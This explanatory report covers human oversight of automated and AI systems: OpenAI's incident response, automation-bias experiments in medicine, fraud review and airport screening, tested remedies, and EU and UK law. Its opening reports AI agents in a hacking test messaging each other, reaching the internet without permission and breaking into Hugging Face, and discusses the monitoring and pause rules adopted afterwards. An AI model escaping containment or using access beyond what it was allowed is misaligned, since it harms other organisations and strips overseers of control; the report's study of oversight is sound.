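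Information was also scattered across teams. In late May, another internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still had not understood the significance of the agents' communication. It is unclear whether the on-call staff in June knew what the other team had seen. Someone who knew about the May activity might have judged the June alert differently.

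Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping the test on 27 June might only have delayed the break-in, which happened two weeks later. OpenAI did stop the tests in July, then restarted them without realising that the agents could still get out.

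#### A 30-minute limit on doubt

OpenAI has since begun paging staff at any hour for its most serious alerts, and whoever responds may end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are now expected to pause the activity.

Tests used to continue unless someone decided to stop them, but now they stop unless someone can show that it is safe to continue. This makes pausing easier for the person on call, who no longer has to prove that something is wrong. Pausing is also the safer default because OpenAI can usually rerun a paused test but cannot undo a break-in at another company.

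Whether the rule would have changed the decision on 27 June depends on what counts as a false alarm. The security tool had correctly detected what the agents were doing, so a strict reading would have required a pause. But staff who thought such behaviour was normal in a hacking test might have called the alert a false alarm and let the test continue. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The June alert reached staff two weeks before the break-in, so an early page is not enough if the people who receive it misjudge it.

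The rule also relies on someone answering the page. OpenAI said in August that it was working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responded within a short time. With that change, a test would stop by default, rather than continue, if an engineer slept through the page.

OpenAI also promised to clarify "decision rights", meaning who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart. This matters because the 30-minute rule names three teams. Suppose each team independently has a 50% chance of wanting to pause in a doubtful case. The test would then pause 87.5% of the time if any one team could order it, but only 12.5% of the time if all three had to agree. Who may approve a restart also matters, given what happened after 7 July.

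Thirty minutes was short compared with the days that the Hugging Face break-in took. At Knight, it would have cost about $300 million.

### The personal cost of an override

Clear authority to overrule a system does not help if using it is bad for the person who has it. An analyst who agrees with the fraud filter usually has nothing to explain. If she overrules it, she may have to write a justification, and if the payment turns out to be fraudulent, her name is on the decision. Managers can give staff further reason not to overrule a system, as some did in the Polish employment offices.

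Suppose an analyst sees a payment that the filter has passed, and thinks there is a chance *p* that it is fraudulent. Let *x* be what she personally suffers for stopping a genuine payment and *y* what she suffers for letting a fraud through. If she considers only herself, she stops the payment when

*p* > *x* / (*x* + *y*)

For the bank, a missed fraud might do 49 times as much harm as a delayed payment, so it would want the analyst to stop any payment with more than a 2% chance of being fraudulent. But customers complain at once about a delayed payment, while few people trace a missed fraud back to her. If a wrongly stopped payment causes her four times as much trouble as a missed fraud, it is in her interest to stop only payments that are more than 80% likely to be fraudulent. When the chance of fraud is between 2% and 80%, the bank would want her to stop the payment, but she would be better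 off letting it through.

Having to justify every override makes this worse, because she has to do it even when she is right. If the justification is at least as much trouble as the blame for a missed fraud, she is never personally better off stopping a payment. Most people also care about doing the job well, so few would follow this calculation strictly. But it shows how an organisation can tell its staff to intervene and still punish them for it. Written justifications do discourage careless overrides, but an organisation could also ask for reasons for a sample of approvals.

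### Doctors, mock juries and AI

Doctors who disagree with an automated system may lose a lawsuit as a result. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on an experiment that Michael Bernstein and colleagues published in *NEJM AI* in 2025. More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two invented malpractice cases, one in which a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain and one in which a radiologist had missed a lung cancer. The information jurors received about AI varied.

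Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and Bettelheim give these results for the brain bleed:

| What jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and how often its all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 73% |

In the lung cancer case, 79% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer. Bernstein thinks jurors may see AI as close to infallible. Telling participants about the AI's error rates made them more sympathetic to the radiologist, which supports this view.

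But jurors could also have had a good reason to be harsher. A radiologist who dismisses a correct warning has had an extra chance to find the bleed, whether the warning came from a person or an AI. The experiment had no version in which a human colleague spotted the bleed, so it cannot show how much of the 17-point increase is specific to AI. The radiologist was also wrong in every version. If a doctor rightly overrules an AI, the patient usually has no injury to sue over, so jurors rarely see correct overrides.

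Another experiment varied the AI's advice as well as the doctor's choice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) described a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The doctor had chosen either a standard or an unusual dose, and the hospital's AI had recommended either that dose or the other one. People rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision. The sample included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts, whereas American courts leave the verdict to a jury.

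| Dose the doctor gave | AI's recommendation | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Same dose | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Unusual dose | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Unusual | Same dose | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Unusual | Standard dose | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that people thought rejecting standard advice was less reasonable than accepting it, but made no clear distinction between accepting and rejecting unusual advice. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose better isolates the effect of the AI's advice. US adults rated the doctor 0.42 points lower for going against the AI, whichever dose the doctor chose. The physicians rated the doctor 0.76 points lower for going against the AI when the dose was unusual, but the 0.24-point drop they gave when it was standard could be due to chance. Among German adults, only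 the drop for the standard dose was clear.

So a doctor can give the usual treatment, see the same bad outcome and look less careful because software had suggested something else. The effect is modest, since every average was above the midpoint of the scale. The study also tested only one invented case, and the researchers excluded nearly half of the American participants for not finishing or for failing attention checks. But *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) ran the same test on 2,000 US adults, and the American results match its findings.

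These experiments suggest that a doctor who fears a lawsuit has a reason to follow the AI, especially when it recommends standard care or flags an abnormality. She might order an extra scan she thinks is unnecessary, which Bernstein calls defensive medicine. Bettelheim reports that, in further work by his group, double-checking the AI's results could reduce the legal risk, if doctors have time to do it.

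Lawsuits involving AI are still rare. Richard Anderson, who runs the largest doctor-owned malpractice insurer in the US, has seen almost none, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law, and what to do about it* (2026). He warns that following AI advice that departs from standard care can also expose a doctor to legal risk. The mock jurors were not noticeably harder on doctors who followed such advice than on those who refused, but a real jury would hear expert witnesses argue about it for days. Doctors can act on their fear of a lawsuit long before courts settle these questions.

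### Elish and the moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over it. She calls this position a "moral crumple zone" because the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the company behind it, just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

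Opinion research in medicine gives her some support. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins University researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, regulators or the health systems that had adopted the technology. *Radiologist burnout* describes a European survey in which 41% of radiologists thought the radiologist would take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

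In Medical Economics' *'An unstable situation'* (2026), Anderson said that the law has established ways to sue doctors and hospitals but almost no precedent for holding AI accountable. A patient's lawyer may pursue the doctor partly because that case is easier to bring.

Bernstein's experiment fits Elish's argument less well. When the AI had also missed the brain bleed, jurors blamed the radiologist slightly less than when there was no AI, and much less when they knew how often its all-clears were wrong. Half of the jurors who weren't told the error rate still sided against her, but she had read the scan herself and could have found the bleed, so they weren't blaming her for something beyond her control.

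Official investigations also often look beyond the person closest to the failure. The SEC brought its case against Knight, not the technician who missed a server. German investigators criticised the air traffic company for leaving one controller on duty at night. In Michigan, the state paid for the false fraud findings. Investigators of Uber's fatal crash came closer to Elish's pattern because they ranked the operator's distraction above the company's failings as a cause, although an attentive operator would have had time to react.

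The argument therefore seems right as a warning about some cases, but too strong as a general rule. It is most convincing where the person had no real chance to intervene. A fair test would keep the accident the same, vary the operator's time and authority, and ask jurors to divide the blame among operator, employer and manufacturer. If the operator's share barely fell as her control decreased, Elish would be right.

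Even where she is right, people may still step in. Someone who expects blame for a disaster has a reason to stop the system early, though the trouble they would face for unnecessary stops may outweigh that reason.

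## Which fixes have been tested

Fear of blame can make a reviewer step in or hold back, so organisations need more dependable ways to improve checking. Researchers have tested several, but nearly all of their trials address reviewers who accept a wrong output in front of them, because volunteers can do that checking task at a computer in an hour. To test how staffing affects who responds to a payment frozen at 2 a.m., a bank would have to change its rota.

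### Judging before seeing the answer

A reviewer could judge each case before seeing the system's output, so that the output doesn't sway her initial judgement. The bank's analyst would mark a payment as genuine or fraudulent, then see the filter's decision, and then keep or change her answer. Psychologists call this kind of measure cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) gave it early support, reporting that it can reduce overreliance on AI.

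In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using an AI as its accuracy fell. Thirty physicians and 18 final-year medical students classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, after being told that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. Half saw the AI's answer before giving their own, while the other half answered first and could then revise. Over four blocks of ten recordings, the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then 0%.

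Judging first did not help overall. Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last, when people who judged first were right 52% of the time and the others 65%. There were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, so every mistake meant agreeing with the AI. People who judged first therefore agreed with it in nearly half the cases, even though they had just formed their own view.

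The trial is stronger evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm. The gap in the last block is less than two standard errors, with 24 people in each group and widely varying scores, so chance could explain it. The researchers also paired each sound in that block with the picture from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. Nobody can tell how much this mismatch affected the result.

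The answers people gave before seeing the AI's answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but people became less confident in them, and this confidence fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively conclude that participants doubted themselves rather than the system, which may explain why the method failed. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly about changes.

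A hospital could have noticed the fault by comparing those first answers with the AI's. Suppose physicians working alone are right 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is 90% accurate, they would agree with it in 70% of cases (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). Agreement would drop to 50% if the AI's accuracy fell to 50%, and to 25% if its accuracy fell to zero. One physician might attribute a few extra disagreements to chance, but a hospital that pooled several hundred first answers would see the drop clearly.

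Judging first may therefore be more useful for collecting monitoring data than for helping the reviewer. It requires an extra decision on every case, although it might also help physicians keep their diagnostic skills. It cannot prevent an omission error on a case the reviewer never opens.

### Warnings and training

Warning people that an AI can make mistakes takes almost no effort. In three experiments reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), people played clinicians and decided whether tissue samples showed an invented disease, based on which of two colours of cell was more common. An AI gave advice on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of the same type. People then classified more samples without the AI. The table gives their error rates on the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

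| Experiment | What people were given | Errors with the AI on | Errors after it was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | AI, no accuracy figure | 29% | 19% |
| 1 | AI, "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | AI, "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 2 (198 adults) | AI, no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 2 | AI, general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 3 (243 adults) | AI, no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | AI, general warning | 32% | 15% |
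| 3 | No AI at any point | 4% | 6% |

The general warning said that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. It cut errors by over 40% in the second experiment. In the third, which was designed to repeat the second, the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. People who saw the warning still made eight times as many errors on these samples as people who had no AI.

Vicente and Matute think their warning protected people more after the AI was switched off. At that point, the people they had warned did not differ significantly from people who had never used the AI, while unwarned users did. But warned and unwarned users did not differ significantly from each other, so this evidence is thin. The evidence for their advice to state a system's error rate instead of its accuracy is also thin. The "20% wrong" group made fewer errors than the "80% correct" group, but chance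 could explain the difference.

The accuracy figures in the first experiment did not make people noticeably worse on samples where the AI was right, but the task was so easy that people hardly needed the AI. On a harder task, a warning might lead them to reject good advice as well as bad.

People can't work out which answers are wrong from a general warning or an overall error rate. In the first experiment, people with no accuracy figure estimated that the AI was wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, and still accepted wrong answers from it. In the first study in Skitka's *Automation*, the students estimated that only about 82% of the automated aid's instructions were correct, when 94% were, and still followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions.

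Training that lets people see a system fail may work better. *Check the box!* (2023), a study of AI-supported hiring, describes earlier process-control experiments in which people who encountered the system's errors during training later relied on it less. It also reports that in the flight-simulator study that compared pairs with people working alone, participants who learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the aid's instructions did better than both those without such training and those who were only prompted to verify.

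In the hiring study, people checked more after learning that the system could make errors, and those who checked more tended to pick more suitable applicants. This does not prove that the information improved their choices, and Vicente and Matute cite the study among those that leave the question open. Relying less on a system helps only if people mainly stop relying on its wrong outputs.

### Signals on individual cases

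A signal that changes from case to case can show a reviewer where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw two nudges, cues that steer a choice without restricting it. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and the second was an accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a coloured light.

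According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, three language models each rate their confidence in ChatGPT's recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the light's color. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Physicians who saw the nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, scores on those cases were about 15 points higher. The gain is large enough to matter, since flawed advice had lowered average scores by 11.6 points in the group's earlier trial, though the two trials tested different physicians.

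The physicians saw both nudges together, so the trial cannot show which one worked. The light seems more likely to have worked, because general accuracy figures had little effect elsewhere. The light is a second opinion from other models, so it helps only if those models notice the error. They may easily spot a mistake that a researcher has planted in a written case, but models trained on similar text may share the mistakes they make on their own. The light could then turn green beside a wrong diagnosis and give the physician another reason to accept it. A trial that used ChatGPT's own errors would be a harder and more useful test.

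### Explanations

An explanation should give a reviewer something to check. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three formats of GPT-4 output in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a study of 101 American radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone, and the others saw GPT-4's output, including any mistakes.

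| What GPT-4 provided | Gain in accuracy over working alone | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 5.0 points (not significant) | 31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 2.5 points (not significant) | 80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |

The last column covers cases where both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong. For the list of five, it shows how often radiologists followed the top diagnosis.

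Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results, and Spitzer and colleagues think it helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as without it (last column), which gives little support for that explanation. Some of the gain may instead have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave a single diagnosis.

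The researchers tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the model was right, step-by-step reasoning still did better. When they looked only at cases where the model was equally right or equally wrong in every format, the benefit was no longer significant, but this left out the cases where the format affected the advice most.

The harm from the ranked list is easier to see, although the formats failed on different cases. Doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses, so the list may have looked as though someone had already weighed the alternatives.

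People without medical training are more easily misled than physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia's department of biomedical informatics, reports that explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when a convincing explanation accompanied bad advice. If both figures for laypeople are percentage points, the earlier break-even formula gives 21/(13 + 21), so the AI would have to be right at least 62% of the time for laypeople to benefit.

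An explanation seems to help when the reader can check it against evidence. A physician, for example, can notice that a test the explanation cites is missing from the patient's file. A reader who can't check an explanation has to judge it by how convincing it sounds. This difference may be why a meta-analysis that Vicente and Matute cited found no significant effect of explanations on the performance of people working with AI, since benefits in some settings could cancel out harm in others.

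Explanations also take time to read. GPT-4's step-by-step answers averaged 189 words, three times the length of its single diagnoses. A radiologist might read that much for a difficult scan, but an analyst with four hundred payments to clear would probably stop reading the explanations.

### Making people answerable for accuracy

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability on a flight simulator in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000). Participants made fewer automation-bias errors when they were answerable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability is meant for reviewers who could check the automated system but have no strong reason to.

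Two other results are less encouraging. The professional pilots in Mosier, Skitka and colleagues' *Automation bias* did no better when researchers made them accountable. In *Check the box!*, people who read that they were responsible for a hiring decision did not check more, although people who read about possible system errors did. Lerner (2003) reviews accountability research more widely and proposes a framework for predicting when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes matters worse.

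Pilots may have gained little from added accountability because they already answer for their flights, while students in a simulator have nothing at stake unless researchers hold them accountable. If that is right, accountability would help most where reviewers face no consequences for approving everything.

What reviewers are held accountable for also matters. If the bank's analyst were held equally accountable for frauds she missed and genuine payments she stopped, instead of only for her overrides, she would have less reason to approve everything. But the bank would need to know which of her decisions were right, and it may not learn of a missed fraud for months.

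### Planted errors

An organisation can find out immediately whether its reviewers catch errors by planting some itself. Airports have done this for years with threat image projection, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. The screener presses a button if she suspects a prohibited item, and the system immediately shows whether the image was a test. If it was, she inspects the bag again without the added image.

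Airports typically add test images to between 1% and 4% of bags to address two causes of missed problems. Real bombs are so rare that screeners could go a whole career without seeing one, and without the test images they would not find out what they had missed.

#### What the scores measure

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) examined nearly 1.2 million test images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared screeners' scores on these images with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of those items. A screener whose image score was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of catching a real item, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%.

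Airport screeners' scores on projected test images reflect how well they find real threats, but the scores are probably too high. Screeners caught a larger share of the projected images than of the real items, so someone who catches 90% of the test images will probably catch fewer than 90% of real threats.

A fair individual score also needs many tests. Statisticians measure this by reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people instead of luck. If a set of tests has reliability *R*, a set *k* times as long has reliability

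*kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

In the first six months of the study, 93 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a rough comparison of groups. A reliability of 0.9, which is preferable when a score affects someone's job, required 357 images, slightly more than the 345 the average screener saw in six months. By the end of the study, a reliability of 0.7 required 189 images because most screeners were catching nearly all of them, which made their scores hard to tell apart.

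Few offices could test each reviewer that often. If the bank planted errors in 3% of the 40 payments an analyst reviewed each day, she would see six tests a week and need about four months to reach 100. The bank could reach 100 much sooner by combining all its analysts' results, which would show whether the team was missing errors but not which analysts were.

#### Whether tests sustain detection

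Buser and colleagues tested whether the method measures performance, not whether it improves it. The average catch rate rose over the four years, but training, experience or familiarity with the images could each explain the rise.

There is still a good theoretical reason to expect a benefit. In the earlier model of the analyst's suspicion scores, she makes the fewest mistakes by becoming stricter as fraud becomes rarer. If 10 payments in 10,000 are fraudulent, she would miss about eight of them. If the bank plants another 300 fraudulent-looking payments and she cannot tell them from real frauds, her best criterion falls from 3.8 to 2.65. She then misses fewer than four of the ten real frauds, but stops about 40 genuine payments instead of one. The bank catches roughly one more fraud for every nine extra false alarms, which is worthwhile if fraud losses are large and the analyst can clear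 a false alarm quickly.

All of this works only if she cannot recognise the tests. If she can, she may look for tests and remain only as strict as before about everything else. Her score would then be excellent, but the real frauds would still get through.

Screeners recognise some tests. Buser and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which screeners thought that about a third of an airport's test images looked unrealistic. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger warn in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* that such images may make the method less effective. Screeners could also recognise tests from repetition. The airport's two image libraries held about 2,000 images, but these showed only about 500 items, each from four angles. At 690 tests a year, an average screener would see each item more than once annually.

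The immediate feedback could also mislead a screener who has seen threats only as test images. When the system indicates that no test is present, she may assume that the bag is safe, even though she pressed the button because she saw something suspicious.

The link with the covert tests suggests that these problems weaken the method but don't make it useless. Airports can replace the easiest images and keep sending people through with real objects. An organisation that oversees AI agents would have to do something similar, for example by building its tests from mistakes the agents have actually made, since reviewers would soon learn to spot an absurdly dangerous command.

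### Limits on load and routing by risk

Planted errors can also show when reviewers are overloaded. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of airport screeners that used projected images. When workload was high, the share of these images they caught dropped by 2% in the first ten minutes and then fell faster. Screeners at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied usually changed position about every 20 minutes.

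This decline supports limits on how long people review without a break, but it does not show what the limit should be. To set one, an organisation would have to compare stints of different lengths and count the time lost when reviewers change over. Limits on cases per hour have a similar basis. Reviewers who rush plausibly miss more, and the research on patent examiners suggests this, but there seem to be no published trials of a cap on the number of AI outputs a person reviews.

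AI agents make the question more pressing because companies can add them much faster than they can hire people. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways multi-agent systems can fail. The report offers a framework for choosing controls and identifies open problems, including a lack of evidence about how these systems fail.

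Routing by risk reduces reviewers' load by sending them only the cases that most need review. In the running example of 1,000 actions with 20 errors, suppose a warning signal flags 80% of the wrong actions and 10% of the correct ones, for a total of 114 flagged actions, 16 of them wrong. A reviewer who reads only those and catches 60% of the errors stops 9.6. If she read all 1,000 actions equally carefully, she would stop 12. Routing therefore keeps 80% of the benefit with 11% of the reading. She might catch more than 60%, since 14% of the actions she sees are wrong instead of 2%.

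The rates in this example are invented, and the result depends entirely on how well the signal identifies errors. A system that is confident when it makes its worst mistakes would flag few of them. Nobody would look at the four unflagged errors, so the organisation should also have someone read a random sample of unflagged cases. Otherwise it could not tell whether the signal still worked.

### Measuring whether review works

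Many organisations already record how often reviewers override a system. They can compare this with how often the system is wrong, but the comparison is easy to misread. With *e*, *d* and *f* as before (the system's error rate, the reviewer's chance of catching a wrong action and her chance of stopping a correct one), she overrides a share

*o* = *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*

of the cases she reviews. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly stops 1% of correct actions overrides 2.2% of cases when the system's error rate is 2%. Someone who overrides 2% of cases at random has almost the same rate and catches only one error in 50. An override rate that matches the error rate is therefore no sign of good review.

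An organisation can use a very low override rate to work out the largest share of errors a reviewer could be catching, without planting any tests. Even if every override is correct, that share cannot exceed the override rate divided by the system's error rate (*o*/*e*). If she overrides 0.5% of cases and the system is wrong in 2%, she catches at most a quarter of its errors.

It needs the error rate, and it cannot get that from the reviewers it is judging. Someone else has to recheck a random sample without seeing either the system's answer or the reviewer's. That is slow when errors are rare, because even a large sample gives only a rough estimate. If the true error rate is 2%, a sample of 1,000 cases could easily contain anywhere from 11 to 29 errors by chance.

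People can catch an AI's errors without improving decisions overall. Schlicker and colleagues propose that oversight succeeds if people and AI together do better than the AI alone or, by a looser standard, no worse than people alone. When the AI in their study was working well, physicians using it scored 81% and the AI alone scored 90%, so they failed the stricter test. Once the AI began to fail, they beat it but did worse than physicians without it. A hospital that measured only overrides would have missed both problems.

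### Causes without a tested remedy

Among fixes for repeated approvals, Anthropic's classifier at least has a measured catch rate. The evidence is much weaker for fixes that address organisational causes. Refusing by default follows from a calculation about harm, and OpenAI adopted its 30-minute pause rule after an accident. As far as the published evidence shows, no controlled trial has tested either of these, adding a second person at night, or giving each alert one named owner.

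Loss of skill has no proven remedy either. The Polish endoscopists' unaided results fell even though they still worked without AI on some days. Whatever caused that drop, a hospital cannot assume that the obvious remedy, a few sessions a week without the system, is enough.

Some of these trials would be fairly easy to run. A bank could put an analyst on call on randomly chosen nights, then compare how many frozen payments were reviewed before the customer's deadline on nights with and without one. It could send half its filter's fault alerts to one named analyst and half to the whole team, and record how long each took to get a response. It could also randomly assign payments that nobody reviewed either to lapse after six hours or to be held until morning. The worse rule would harm customers during the trial, but they already face that harm when a bank picks a rule without testing it.

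## What laws and regulators require

Most laws that require human oversight specify qualities or powers the reviewer must have, such as competence or the authority to change the result, but do not require organisations to test whether the oversight works. Fewer set how many reviewers must be on duty, how quickly they must respond or what happens if they don't.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use the systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training,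 authority and support (SpringLex, *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*).

Neither article sets a number of reviewers or a response time, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. An employer could argue that one well-trained recruiter with full authority is enough, even if nobody covers for her when she is away. A regulator could reply that oversight is not effective when no overseer is present, but it would have to establish this case by case.

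The two articles probably would not apply to a fraud filter like the bank's, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but makes an exception for systems that detect financial fraud.

The two articles do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published that July, postponed them. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

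#### Who has to deal with automation bias

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, which it describes as a possible tendency to rely on the system's output automatically or too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no other EU law that explicitly mentions a cognitive bias. They found little in the Act's drafting history to explain why it names automation bias rather than, for example, algorithm aversion.

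Their main criticism is that the Act places the duty on the wrong company, or at least on only one of the companies that should have it. The provider of a hiring system controls its screens and instructions, but the employer decides how many applications each recruiter handles, what training recruiters get and whether anyone objects when they overrule a score. Automation bias arises in the employer's office, and the employer controls many of its causes, yet the Act mentions it only among the provider's duties.

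Laux and Ruschemeier propose reading the two articles together. If a recruiter needs "competence" and "support" to oversee a system, and the Act treats automation bias as a threat to oversight, then the recruiter's employer should also have to address the causes of that bias that the employer controls. They call this reading plausible, but no court has had the chance to adopt it.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue that putting a notice on the screen is not enough, because Article 14 requires effective oversight and a provider cannot know that its notice is effective without checking. Trials of warnings support them, since the same warning cut errors sharply in one experiment and hardly at all in the next. Awareness of bias is also only a means of reducing errors. Giving a recruiter fewer applications could help her catch more errors without making her any more aware of her bias, but Article 14 does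 not clearly require that.

The duty could also lead providers to warn too much. A provider that casts doubt on every score can say that it has warned people, but when recruiters reject good recommendations as a result, the employer and the recommended applicants lose out.

#### Proving a breach

A provider that breaches Article 14 can face a substantial fine, but a regulator would struggle to prove that automation bias had occurred. One wrong approval does not prove bias, because unbiased people also make mistakes. Re-running the work as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect cases to depend on expert witnesses who examine the conditions of review, including time stamps showing how long each decision took.

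To identify automation bias, even experts need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a system that selects applicants for interview, whose provider treats it as fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. The system invites four of ten men and three of ten women, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's and the result fails the provider's test. But one more invitation to a woman would have made the rates equal, and a recruiter might reasonably accept the list. The provider's threshold also does not determine whether the list is lawful under EU discrimination law. If the recruiter accepts the list, the figures are therefore not enough to tell whether she deferred to the system or used her judgement.

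Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to require both providers and deployers to follow the current state of research on how people work with AI. The requirements could then improve as the evidence does. This would help less with staffing and response times, which researchers have hardly tested.

Providers can also keep a system on the Act's list outside Article 14 by deciding for themselves that it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only looks for deviations from earlier decisions and is not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper review. Software that flags a teacher's unusual marks might qualify. If the teacher then changes the marks to match her usual pattern without rereading the work, the software has influenced the result in the way Article 14 is meant to guard against.

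#### Two people for biometric matches

The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces from a street camera against a database. DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, quotes the Act as barring deployers from acting on a match unless at least two competent people with authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

Under this rule, the deployer cannot act on a match that only one person has confirmed, even if the other reviewer never answers. The word "separately" also matters, because a second reviewer who sees the first one's answer may rely on it.

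The two-person requirement has a wide exception, however. It does not apply to police, migration, border control or asylum uses where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. In these settings, a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border.

### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR and UK law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person consents.

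Under guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities endorsed in 2018, a company cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve". The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the result does not count, so a doctor who signed denials in about a second each, as Cigna's did, would almost certainly fail this test.

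The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to a woman being refused a loan. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that the court looked at the whole process of granting the loan, not just at whether a loan officer formally had the final say. They conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR. They also note that an outsider can hardly ever prove that a human really made the decision, which limits what a rejected applicant can do with the ruling.

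The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act lets organisations make more decisions this way, though it keeps tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. The UK regulator's guidance on AI describes meaningful reviewers as people who weigh and interpret a recommendation, can go against it and consider other factors.

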